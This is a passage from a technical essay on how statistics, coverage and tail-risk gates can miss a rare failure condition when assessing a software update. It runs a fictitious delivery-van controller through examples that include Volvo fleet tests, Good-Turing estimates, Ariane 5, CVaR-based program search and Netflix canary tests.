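Statisticians have also developed methods for continuous monitoring. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the test, calculated so that every interval contains the true value with a stated probability for the whole series. The team can check the results at any time, but the intervals are wider as a result. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) extends confidence sequences to outcomes that arrive late, including cases in which the change being tested affects the delay. Other sequential tests compare whole distributions instead of averages.

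When conditions change over time, the better version may depend on how long the team waits. A van controller that is ahead in a dry September could be behind by January. The intervals from Lindon and Kallus's method therefore describe only what the team has learned so far, and they do not present the method as a way to stop early and declare a winner.

A canary release limits how many people a bad version can harm, but it does little to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the delivery company makes a million trips a day and gives the variant 1% of them. The variant would then fail in X about once every 20 days, instead of five times a day across the whole fleet. If the company widened the release after a week, there would be about a 70% chance that the variant had not yet failed in X. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, the company would have to hold the release at 1% for about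 60 days.

Littlewood uses a simple Bayesian argument to show that a system that has run for some time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again without failing. A week of the canary release amounts to 70,000 trips, so a week without a failure gives only a 50:50 chance that the next 70,000 trips will also be free of failures. After full release, the fleet would make that many trips in less than two hours.

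### A/B tests in vehicle fleets

Carmakers have fewer units to experiment on than websites do. Even the most popular car models sell only about 100,000 a year, according to *Size matters?* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities. A test may also apply only to one model with a particular motor in one region, which leaves far fewer cars.

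Their own test used 28 cars that company employees drove as family cars. The software under test predicted the driver's route to save energy. The researchers recorded how people used the cars for 20 weeks, then made 1,000 random splits into two groups of 14 and kept the one whose groups were most alike on six features of use. One group received the new software settings for two weeks. This design reduced the standard deviation of the energy measure by about 38% compared with measuring the same cars before and after the change.

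In a second study, reported in *Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation* (2022), Liu, Mattos and colleagues evaluated energy-management software that could, for example, shift down a gear before a hill. The software affected engine control, so they did not want to give it to many customers. They installed it in 38 cars leased to employees, rather than assigning cars at random, and compared these with 1,100 customers' cars running the existing software. All the cars were in Sweden, and they made 421,881 trips between October 2020 and March 2021.

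Employees may drive differently from other customers, so in a direct comparison, a difference between drivers could look like an effect of the software. The researchers therefore used propensity-score matching. They used 14 features, such as average speed, trip length and outside temperature, to estimate how likely each car was to be in the treated group. They then paired every treated car with an untreated one that had a similar estimate. Before matching, the average estimate was about 0.03 for untreated cars and 0.06 for treated ones. Afterwards, it was almost the same in both groups.

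The treated cars used less fuel, but the estimated saving depended on the matching method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the saving was 0.024 with one method and 0.036 with the other, a wide gap for a quantity that every car records on every trip.

Matching can make small groups more alike and reduce the noise from differences between drivers. This works well for fuel consumption because each trip adds a measurement. However, matching can balance only the features that researchers recorded, whereas random assignment also balances unrecorded ones, apart from chance differences. If employees kept their tyres in better condition and nobody recorded it, that advantage would look like an effect of the software.

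No form of matching can supply failures that did not happen or conditions that no treated car met. The method requires both treated and untreated cars in every combination of the recorded features. If only untreated cars drove through standing water at night, the researchers would have nothing to compare them with. If the 38 treated cars had driven as often as the rest, they would have made about 14,000 trips, which in the running example would include X once or twice. Even with no collisions, the rule of three would allow more than 200 failures per million trips. The Volvo studies' designs make sense for measuring energy and fuel use, as they did, but the same numbers of cars could not show that a rare type of collision had not become more common.

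### What the old version's record is worth

The delivery company also has the baseline's record from years of service and must decide how much of it to count for the variant. Littlewood recommends counting none of it after a correction, since the new version might be much worse. At the other extreme, a company could count all of it, as if the variant had produced it.

Restarting the test record from zero after a fix can be less cautious than keeping it. Suppose a program fails once during a long test and is then corrected. Discarding the whole record removes the failure as well as the successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping both, and assuming the correction changed nothing, is the more conservative way to decide how much more testing to require.

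Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and others, is a more general way to combine earlier evidence with a new test. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which describes how probable each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. Few engineers could defend a full prior, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as "we are 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 10 per million". Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

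Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all of its probability on just two failure rates. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p, a somewhat higher figure. After n trips without a failure, the confidence the assessor can justify is

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If the assessor's belief is right, the formula assumes the system's failure rate is ε, the highest rate that belief allows. If the belief is wrong, the formula assumes a rate just above p, because an unacceptable system is hardest to expose by testing when it only just misses the requirement.

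Suppose the delivery company's engineers are 80% sure, before the test, that the variant fails at most 10 times per million trips, and they want to claim that it fails at most 20 times per million. After 10,000 clean trips, their confidence in the claim rises from 80% to about 82%. They would need about 156,000 clean trips to reach 95%. If they had started at 90%, about 75,000 would be enough. Strong prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but it has to come from outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest verified safety subsystems, simulation, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

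To use the old version's record, the assessor adds a belief, held with a stated confidence, that the new version is no worse than the old. The previous section showed what this belief implies for the expected failure rate before any new testing. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to self-driving software updates by treating the failure rates before and after an update as two unknown but related quantities.

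*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example in which the software stays the same but the season changes. A self-driving car has driven in a city through the winter, and the assessor wants to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is also 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

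With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the justified confidence is about 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. More winter driving after that adds little confidence, because the assessor's original beliefs limit how high it can go. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones. The paper leaves the combination of a new season and new software to future work.

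The method is hard to apply to a software update for two reasons. First, the assessor has to justify the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the old version's record cannot justify it because it contains no data on the new code. Second, the usual calculations treat scenarios as independent, but vans on the same flooded road on the same night are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

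More careful statistics would not reveal the problem in X either. The variant is no worse than the baseline overall, so an assessor who correctly applied the method to the overall rate would justifiably become more confident in the variant.

Assessors can apply this reasoning in stages or to separate conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues. A developer starts with a small deployment, calculates a conservative probability that it will run without failure for a limited period, and expands it as the failure-free record grows. This gives a canary release a statistical basis, but only for the overall failure rate. *CUBICS* estimates a separate failure probability for each situation, so the company could record the variant's results in X separately,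 but only if its list of situations included standing water at night.

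## Conditions the test never sampled

A team can lack two different kinds of knowledge about a controller. It may know that a condition exists, such as driving on ice, but not how often the controller fails in it. More runs on ice will answer that. If a condition isn't on the team's list at all, the team knows neither the failure rate there nor how much future use will fall in such conditions. Splitting the average failure rate R separates the two unknowns:

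R = Σ p(c) × f(c) + U × f(new)

The sum now covers only conditions that occurred in the test. U is the share of use in all other conditions, which statisticians call the unseen or missing mass, and f(new) is the average failure rate in those conditions. Some of them are familiar but did not occur during the test, like snow during a summer test. Others are ones nobody has thought of.

The test can't measure f(new), because it contains no trips in those conditions. Surprisingly, though, it does contain enough information to estimate U.

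### Estimating the unseen share

Ecologists noticed long ago that the rare species in a catch provide information about the species missing from it, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts. Alan Turing developed an estimate based on this idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the delivery company labels each of the variant's 10,000 test trips with a type of condition, such as "motorway, rain, night, full load". Forty types turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types seen once, s, by the number of observations, n:

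U ≈ s/n = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

At a million trips a day, the fleet would at first make about 4,000 trips a day in types of condition that never occurred in the variant's test trips. Condition X, standing water at night, accounts for only 100 trips a day, so it could easily be one of those types.

Exactly 40 of the 10,000 trips were of a type that no other trip shared, so each of those 40 would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999. If the trips are independent and come from the same mix, any of the 10,000 was equally likely to come last, so 40 in 10,000 is a fair estimate of the chance that the next trip will be of a new type.

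The algebra gives almost the same answer. A type with share p appears exactly once in n trips with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), and fails to appear with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

Expected value of s/n = Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c))^(n−1)

Expected value of U = Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c))^n

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare type, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) uses the same leave-one-out idea and extends it to the unseen part of a chosen region. The company could, for example, estimate how much of its night driving falls in new types.

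If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.24% to 0.56% for the share of use in unseen types. A related estimate puts the share in types seen only once at 2 × 15/10,000, or 0.3%. Together, about 0.7% of future trips would fall in types that had appeared once or not at all in the variant's trips. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) generalises this to the share of use in conditions observed fewer than any chosen number of times, since a single trip is hardly better evidence than none.

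A test with no failures can still miss a high failure rate in conditions it never sampled. By the rule of three, 10,000 trips without a failure put an upper limit of about 300 per million on the overall failure rate. If new types make up 0.4% of trips, the variant could fail on 7.5% of those trips and still be within that limit, and in X it fails on 5% of them.

### What the estimate assumes

The main assumption is that the observations are independent draws from a fixed operational profile. Suppose 30 vans drive through standing water at night during a single flood in the test. The company would count that type 30 times and add nothing to s, even though it has met only one flood. It could avoid this by counting nights instead of trips. The number of types seen on only one night, divided by the number of nights, estimates how many new types to expect on the next night.

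If the test runs in a dry fortnight, the estimate describes other dry fortnights, and no formula can correct it for winter.

The company's 0.4% also depends on how finely it divides conditions. If its records show only "wet" and "night", a trip through standing water is recorded as any other wet night, and X never counts as a new type. If the company described every trip in full detail, every trip would be unique and U would be 100%. Pal and colleagues show this effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. They started with 14 activities, then distinguished 44 states by adding the tilt of the sensor, and 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The share of use with too few observations rose as the division became finer.

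### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest, where each input is an insect and the path it takes through the program is its species. Testers can then use the number of paths seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next input will take a new path. If no input has crashed the program so far, the result is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one will.

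Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next path is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have wrongly concluded that new paths were becoming more common. That time was about 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, although new paths had become roughly nine times rarer.

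AFL doesn't fully meet the assumption of a fixed profile, because it keeps inputs that found new paths and makes variations of them. Böhme tested the method on six programs and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer. However, the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

A fuzzer's inputs also depend on the tool's random choices. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, instead apply s/n to reports from beta testers, so that each defect counts according to how many users encounter it. They propose the result as an upper bound for release decisions, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, but the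 estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples.

They also argue that one defect can hide others, for example when a crash stops users from reaching the next screen. Users can reach the hidden defects only by getting past the first, so in the version under test, the hidden ones can't affect more users than the first does. Once a developer fixes a common crash, however, many users reach code that nobody has tested, and the old reports contain no information about it.

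### The heavy-tail argument

A team might hope to reduce the unseen share by driving, finding faults and fixing them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains why this could be very slow. He compares two imaginary cases in which a self-driving car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. In both, the developer drives a billion test miles and corrects every fault found:

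| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds found in the test | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

If there are many kinds of rare event, the developer would correct almost 1,000 faults and end up with a car only about 1% safer. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare events together make up a large part of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that such a car would also need to detect surprises, so that it can stay safe in situations it has not seen before.

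The argument holds if the tail is heavy, but Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. In a later essay on edge cases, he points out that robotaxi companies use remote staff to help cars in unfamiliar situations, and he regards this as an admission that they cannot catch every edge case. This is only indirect evidence, because a company might also use remote staff for common problems that would be expensive to automate.

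Ordinary software has many rare faults. In Littlewood's IBM figures, about a third of faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives over 60% for the same company's software. But having many rare faults doesn't mean that they dominate the risk. A thousand such faults would together cause about one failure in five years of use. For rare faults to dominate, there would have to be very many more of them, or the common faults would have to be gone already.

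Some systems have a limited number of rare conditions, and testing can find nearly all of them. After a week of fuzzing, Böhme had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths in the image library. But a fixed program has far fewer possible conditions than a public road, where new vehicles, signs and habits keep appearing.

A developer could test the heavy-tail claim with its own records. If Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise existed, about 990 of the first thousand surprises would be the only one of their kind, compared with almost none if there were only 100 kinds. The claim would be weaker if the share of one-off surprises fell quickly as a fleet drove further, or if separate fleets in similar cities kept finding the same ones. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman recommends tracking how often new edge cases appear, with separate counts for perception and planning.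 He warns that a million miles without a new edge case shows only that new ones have become hard to find, not that the developer has found them all.

### What coverage leaves open

Teams often use coverage to decide when they have tested enough. Coverage is the percentage of some list that the tests have exercised, so its meaning depends on the list:

| Coverage of | At 100% | What can still be missing |
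|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests have run every statement or branch | Input values that make a correct-looking statement fail |
| Requirements | Every written requirement has a test | Requirements that nobody wrote |
| Scenarios | Every listed scenario has run | Unlisted scenarios, and other speeds or distances within a listed one |
| Combinations | Every chosen combination of factors has run | Factors left out, and values between those tested |

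The delivery company's tests could fully cover its code, requirements and scenarios and still miss X. The grip estimator runs on every trip, so any test executes its code. A daylight test on a wet track would cover the requirement to slow down when grip is low. The list of scenarios might include standing water and night driving separately but not together.

In an example from Koopman's essay, what the car must do depends on how a person, a pole and a stop sign are combined. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A test suite could cover people, poles and stop signs thoroughly without including either scene.

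With 20 factors that can each take 5 values, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. A fleet that made a million trips a day and never repeated a combination would need about 261,000 years to try them all. Many combinations are impossible, such as snow at 30 °C, and many others make no difference to the controller, so the real number of distinct situations is smaller. But a team needs to understand the controller well before it can safely treat two combinations as the same. (Combinatorial test generation reduces the work by covering, for example, every pair of values.)

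A controller that passes a test scenario may still fail variations of it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) identify two assumptions behind common test methods: that a car which passes a difficult test will also pass easier versions of it, and that a car which completes a manoeuvre will also complete it when the test starts partway through, from a state the car reached in the first run. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not behave in these ways. For such a controller, one successful run per scenario is weak evidence that it will pass variations of that scenario.

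### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design can't cope with the situation. It divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the delivery company:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry road in daylight | Thick fog that engineers know will blind the cameras |
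| Unknown | An unlisted road surface that the controller handles well | Standing water at night, before anyone finds the fault |

The developer tries to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to find unknown hazards before it can deal with them. The Good-Turing estimate helps measure the size of the unknown part, but it doesn't separate harmless scenarios from hazardous ones.

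Koopman thinks the standard's approach works well when a team can easily discover the edge cases. A driver-assistance system that corrects nine out of ten driver errors is useful even if it misses the tenth, as long as it doesn't cause a crash itself. A self-driving car has no driver to catch what it misses. Koopman describes a test vehicle in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because it assumed an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles would not have exposed this problem if the simulator contained no kangaroos.

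Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing needs a statistical foundation because a team that has covered every scenario on its list still doesn't know how likely the next scenario in real use is to end in a crash. To estimate that probability, the team has to know how often each scenario occurs and how often the car fails in it. Without such an estimate, the team also has no principled way to decide when to stop testing.

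The number of faults found is a poor measure of how much testing reduces risk. Zhao and colleagues contrast faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years with faults that each cause one every five years. Fixing one of the common faults prevents as many failures as fixing 1,000 of the rare ones. Directed tests of difficult scenarios may find more faults, while ordinary driving tends to find the faults that cause failures more often. Using simple mathematical models, the researchers show that neither method is always better at reducing risk. The models are proofs of concept, so they can't be used to determine which method is better for a particular car.

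This comparison measures benefit by average safety. For situational safety, even a very rare fault may be worth finding.

### Ariane 5 and a change of operational profile

All of these estimates describe the mix of conditions in which the team collected its data. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because software from Ariane 4 received values outside that mix. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and ran practically the same software as on Ariane 4.

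One part of the software aligned the system before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had arranged this more than ten years earlier so that an Ariane countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, a feature they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked well.

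Ariane 5 also built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the alignment code tried to convert a value related to that speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error. The software shut down its processor after any such error because its design assumed that a random hardware fault had occurred and the backup would take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The flight computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

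Since the alignment code also ran after lift-off on Ariane 4, the faulty conversion must have run on those flights without trouble. Code coverage would have shown it as tested. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the other three could never become too large. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

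Requirements coverage would not have helped either, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously, but not with that trajectory. The full-flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. It concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

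Even an accurate estimate of unseen mass from Ariane 4's flights would not have helped with Ariane 5, because the dangerous speeds never occurred in Ariane 4's flight profile but occurred on every flight in Ariane 5's. The project had the trajectory data, so the speeds were missing only from the specification that guided the tests.

The delivery company could make the same mistake with no change to the code, by moving its vans to a wetter city. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman warns that each change in the operating environment, like each software update, can invalidate earlier experience. The Ariane 5 inquiry board thought that suppliers of mission-critical equipment should have to declare its operating limits, so that engineers can compare them with the new use. The company could record the ranges of speed, rainfall and wheel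 slip in which the controller has operated, and treat any use outside them as untested. This would catch a change like Ariane 5's, but not a change in something the company doesn't record, such as reflections on standing water.

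## Gate criteria that weigh the tail and each condition

The delivery company could run the same test but judge the variant by its worst trips, by the whole distribution of outcomes, or against a limit for each condition, instead of by its average. Each of these rules catches some variants that an average would pass, but misses others.

Most of them need a more detailed measurement than "collision" or "no collision". With a yes-or-no outcome, the worst 5% of trips are the few collisions plus many uneventful trips, so the failure rate in that 5% is the overall rate multiplied by 20. The baseline would score 402 per million and the variant 300, so the variant would pass again.

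Suppose the company also calculates each trip's excess speed, which is the van's speed minus the highest speed from which it could have stopped in time, measured at the trip's worst moment. A negative value is a safety margin. In condition X, standing water at night, the variant's excess speed is 30 km/h higher than the baseline's would have been, and on all other trips it is 0.1 km/h lower. These figures are also fictitious.

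### Percentiles and the single worst case

The 95th percentile of excess speed is the value that 95% of trips do not exceed. A gate that only requires the variant's 95th percentile to be no higher than the baseline's could miss unsafe behaviour in X. X makes up only 0.01% of trips, so the variant's behaviour there can hardly move any percentile below the 99.99th. In a test of 10,000 trips, the 99.99th percentile depends on one or two trips. A percentile also doesn't measure how severe the worst trips are. The trips above it could exceed it by 1 km/h or 50 km/h, and it would stay the same.

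A gate that compares each version's worst trip accounts for severity, but a single trip then decides the result, and that trip might be a sensor glitch. A version's worst result also can't improve as it makes more trips, so the version with more trips tends to look more dangerous.

*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. The method uses a language model to write programs for tasks such as packing items into bins as they arrive. It periodically searches near the training data for inputs on which the best program so far does badly, and adds them to the test set. It then ranks programs by their mean score over the enlarged set. In principle it should use their worst score, but a few outliers could then dominate the selection and make it unstable.

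The added inputs did help when the mix of items changed. On five unfamiliar mixes of 5,000 items, programs from an earlier method used on average 4.8% more bins than a theoretical minimum. RAISE's programs used 1.7% to 2.9% more than that minimum, depending on how far from the training data RAISE searched, and BestFit, a simple classical rule, used 1.9% more.

### Averaging the tail and pairing the runs

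To calculate conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level, the company would sort its 10,000 trips by excess speed and average the top 500. CVaR reflects how bad all 500 of those trips were, so no single trip determines it.

But a bad outcome may only mean that the trip was hard. Any controller has less margin on ice than on dry asphalt. A paired comparison removes this effect by running both versions on the same workload and subtracting one result from the other.

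Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, combine the two ideas in a method called TAILOR. It uses a language model to write heuristics, which are quick rules for making good but not necessarily optimal decisions, for managing computer systems. For a workload I, let H(I) be the cost under the existing heuristic and H′(I) the cost under the candidate. The paired difference is

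Δ(I) = H′(I) − H(I)

A negative difference is an improvement, and a positive one is a regression. TAILOR searches for the candidate with the lowest average over the worst 5% of differences (the CVaR of Δ at the 5% level).

If that average is negative, the candidate must also be better on average over all workloads, because the mean of the worst 5% is never lower than the mean of everything. It must also have a better tail, measured by how far each heuristic falls short of the best possible cost, OPT:

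H′ − OPT = (H − OPT) + Δ

CVaR(H′ − OPT) ≤ CVaR(H − OPT) + CVaR(Δ)

The second line holds because the CVaR of a sum is never greater than the sum of the CVaRs. The two parts may be at their worst on different workloads, so adding their separate worst cases can overstate the total but never understate it. Therefore, if CVaR(Δ) is negative, the candidate's worst shortfalls are smaller on average than the baseline's. This check doesn't require calculating OPT, which is often impractical for large workloads.

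Percentiles do not have this property. Suppose the baseline falls short of the optimum by 10 on 4% of workloads, and the candidate does 10 worse than the baseline on a different 4%. Each gap affects fewer than 5% of workloads, so its 95th percentile is zero. But the candidate falls short of the optimum by 10 on 8% of workloads, so the 95th percentile of its shortfall is 10.

The company could pair trips only in simulation, because a delivery van in the live A/B test cannot make the same trip with both software versions.

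### The GPU-admission experiment

In their main example, Karimi and colleagues used real request streams from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Requests to a language model arrive one at a time and compete for a fixed amount of space in a batch on a graphics processor (GPU). The program must accept or reject each request without information about how many more will come, and the goal is to maximize the total value of the accepted requests. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival.

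Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate programs. The researchers trained on two days of requests and tested on five later days. They varied only the score used to rank programs, and ran the search five times with each. The table gives averages over those runs, as percentages of the baseline's average where a change in value is meant:

| Score used to rank programs | Average improvement | Streams with a regression | Average change in the worst 5% |
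|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 25.7% | 6.4% | 7.4% worse |
| Mean paired difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Mean paired difference, with difficult real streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| 95th percentile of cost | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% better |
| 95th percentile of paired difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| 99th percentile of paired difference | 8.7% | Under 0.01% | 4.6% better |
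| CVaR of paired difference (TAILOR) | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| None (a published rule designed by people) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% better |

The mean-optimised programs regressed mainly on short streams. They rejected low-value requests to save space in the batch for higher-value ones. This worked well on long streams, but on short streams the higher-value requests often never came, and the space stayed empty. In the mean, large gains on long streams outweighed these losses. The programs that TAILOR found limited how many requests they rejected early on.

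Adding hard inputs did not solve the problem as long as the mean determined the ranking. RAISE changed the value of requests but not the length of each stream, which was the factor that mattered most. The search that added difficult real streams did vary length, but it left even more regressions. Finding a hard input doesn't settle how much it should count against gains elsewhere.

Mean cost and mean paired difference should rank programs identically, because they differ only by the baseline's cost, so the gap between 6.4% and 7.5% is due to chance in the searches. The gap between these rows and the CVaR row is much larger, but TAILOR's programs achieved less than half the average improvement of those ranked by mean paired difference. This trade-off did not appear in two other case studies, on packing virtual machines onto servers and choosing server locations, where TAILOR's programs were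 better than the mean-optimised ones both on average and in the tail.

These programs allocate computing resources, so a regression costs performance and injures nobody. All the results come from the team that developed TAILOR.

### Certifying an improvement

A negative CVaR in a sample could be luck. Karimi and colleagues therefore tested each finished program on about 28,000 new workloads and calculated an upper limit on the true CVaR with 99% confidence. They certified the program only if this limit was negative. (For virtual machines, they could test every case in the data set and needed no such limit.)

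| Task | Runs certified, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| GPU admission | 5 |
| Virtual-machine packing | 5 |
| Packing with all items known in advance | 5 |
| Routing network traffic | 4 |
| Server placement | 3 |
| Matching with arrivals one at a time | 2 |
| Packing with arrivals one at a time | 0 |

In total, 24 of 35 runs earned a certificate. A run without one is inconclusive, not necessarily worse than the baseline. On the last task, the candidates improved average performance, but the researchers could not show an improved tail in any run. They also tried optimising programs to minimise the largest shortfall on small problems, where they could calculate the optimum. On the same task, these programs regressed on 11% of large workloads, compared with 0.08% for programs ranked by CVaR.

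The sample may have missed the worst workloads, so with 28,000 sampled, the calculation assumes that the worst 0.9% of all workloads have the greatest possible regression, M. The researchers had to derive M from the program and the limits on its inputs, because it could not be found from the observed regressions. M can be zero for a program that knows all the items in advance, if it compares its solution with the baseline's and returns the better one. A program that must act as requests arrive cannot do this because it cannot take back a decision, and the same is true of software that controls a van.

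A certificate also applies only to the mix of workloads and the metric used in the test. Many of the server-placement programs exceeded their time limit on new workloads, even though the search had rejected candidates that were too slow in training.

No candidate can earn a certificate if the baseline is already optimal on more than 5% of workloads. Nothing can improve on it there, so the worst 5% of differences can't be negative. For this reason, the researchers ruled out an eighth task before searching. Collisions have the same problem, because the delivery company's baseline completes more than 99.99% of trips without one and no variant can do better on those trips. The company would have to use a graded measure, such as excess speed, or set a small positive limit on added collisions. With such a limit, collisions avoided on dry roads could not cancel new ones in X, because the avoided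 ones would fall outside the worst 5%.

### How a tail average can still miss condition X

Short streams were common enough to affect the worst 5% of results noticeably, but condition X is not. Even if every X trip falls in that 5%, X makes up only 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2%, of it. The paired CVaR of the variant's excess speed is

0.002 × 30 − 0.998 × 0.1 ≈ −0.04 km/h

The result is negative, so the variant passes. The proof still holds, because the average of the worst 5% has improved. The gate would accept an increase of up to about 50 km/h in X, because the 0.1 km/h improvement applies to 499 times as many trips in the tail as the increase does. Averaging over the tail dilutes the increase in X, just as averaging over all trips does.

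If the company averaged only the worst 1 in 10,000 trips, that tail would consist entirely of X trips, and the CVaR would be 30 km/h. But a test of 10,000 simulated trips would contain about one trip from that tail. With the certification method above, the company would need more than 230 million paired trips before the result depended on anything but M.

If the test contains no X trips, X has no effect on a percentile, a worst case or a CVaR at any level. Only the limit M could then protect the company, and M has to come from analysing the code.

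### Netflix's comparison of whole distributions

Another way to avoid choosing a tail level is to compare the two versions at every level. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents such a test for canary releases at Netflix. One of its main measures is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video.

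Two versions can have the same mean delay while one has a heavier tail. Suppose one version delays every play by 2 seconds, while another delays 99% of plays by 1.9 seconds and the rest by 11.9 seconds, so the mean is 2 seconds for both. Extra delay also matters more to viewers with slow connections, who already wait longest and are most likely to cancel, but an average gives each extra second the same weight for everyone.

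The alternative is stochastic ordering. A variant's delays are stochastically no larger than the baseline's if, for every delay x, at least as large a share of its plays start within x:

F_variant(x) ≥ F_baseline(x) for every x

Equivalently, the variant has no greater expected harm under any measure of harm that never falls as delay increases. Engineers can therefore disagree about how much worse a 12-second wait is than a 2-second wait and still agree on which version is better.

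During the canary release, the test estimates both curves and draws a band of uncertainty around each. It raises an alarm as soon as the bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction. The bands are confidence sequences, so developers can check them as often as they like. Developers also choose a tolerance, and the test accepts the variant once the bands show with statistical confidence that any harmful difference is smaller than that tolerance.

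In one canary release, the test detected an increase in play delay after about 65 seconds. The median had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices. Failed plays have no delay to measure, so the test compared the time between successful starts and detected the problem in about 11 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, Netflix's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

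Both faults produced differences large enough to show up within seconds. A rare fault barely moves the curves. Suppose the variant drives more than 20 km/h too fast on every X trip, and the baseline never does. The curves then differ by only 0.0001 at that speed. For a single check at the end of the test, the number of trips needed with each version to estimate the difference to within r, at significance level α, is

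n = 2 × ln(4/α) / r²

With α at 5% and r at 0.0001, this is about 880 million trips per version. At a million trips a day across both versions, the company would need almost five years to collect them, and continuous checking would take longer. If the company chose a tolerance of 1%, the test would eventually accept the variant, since X affects far fewer than 1% of trips.

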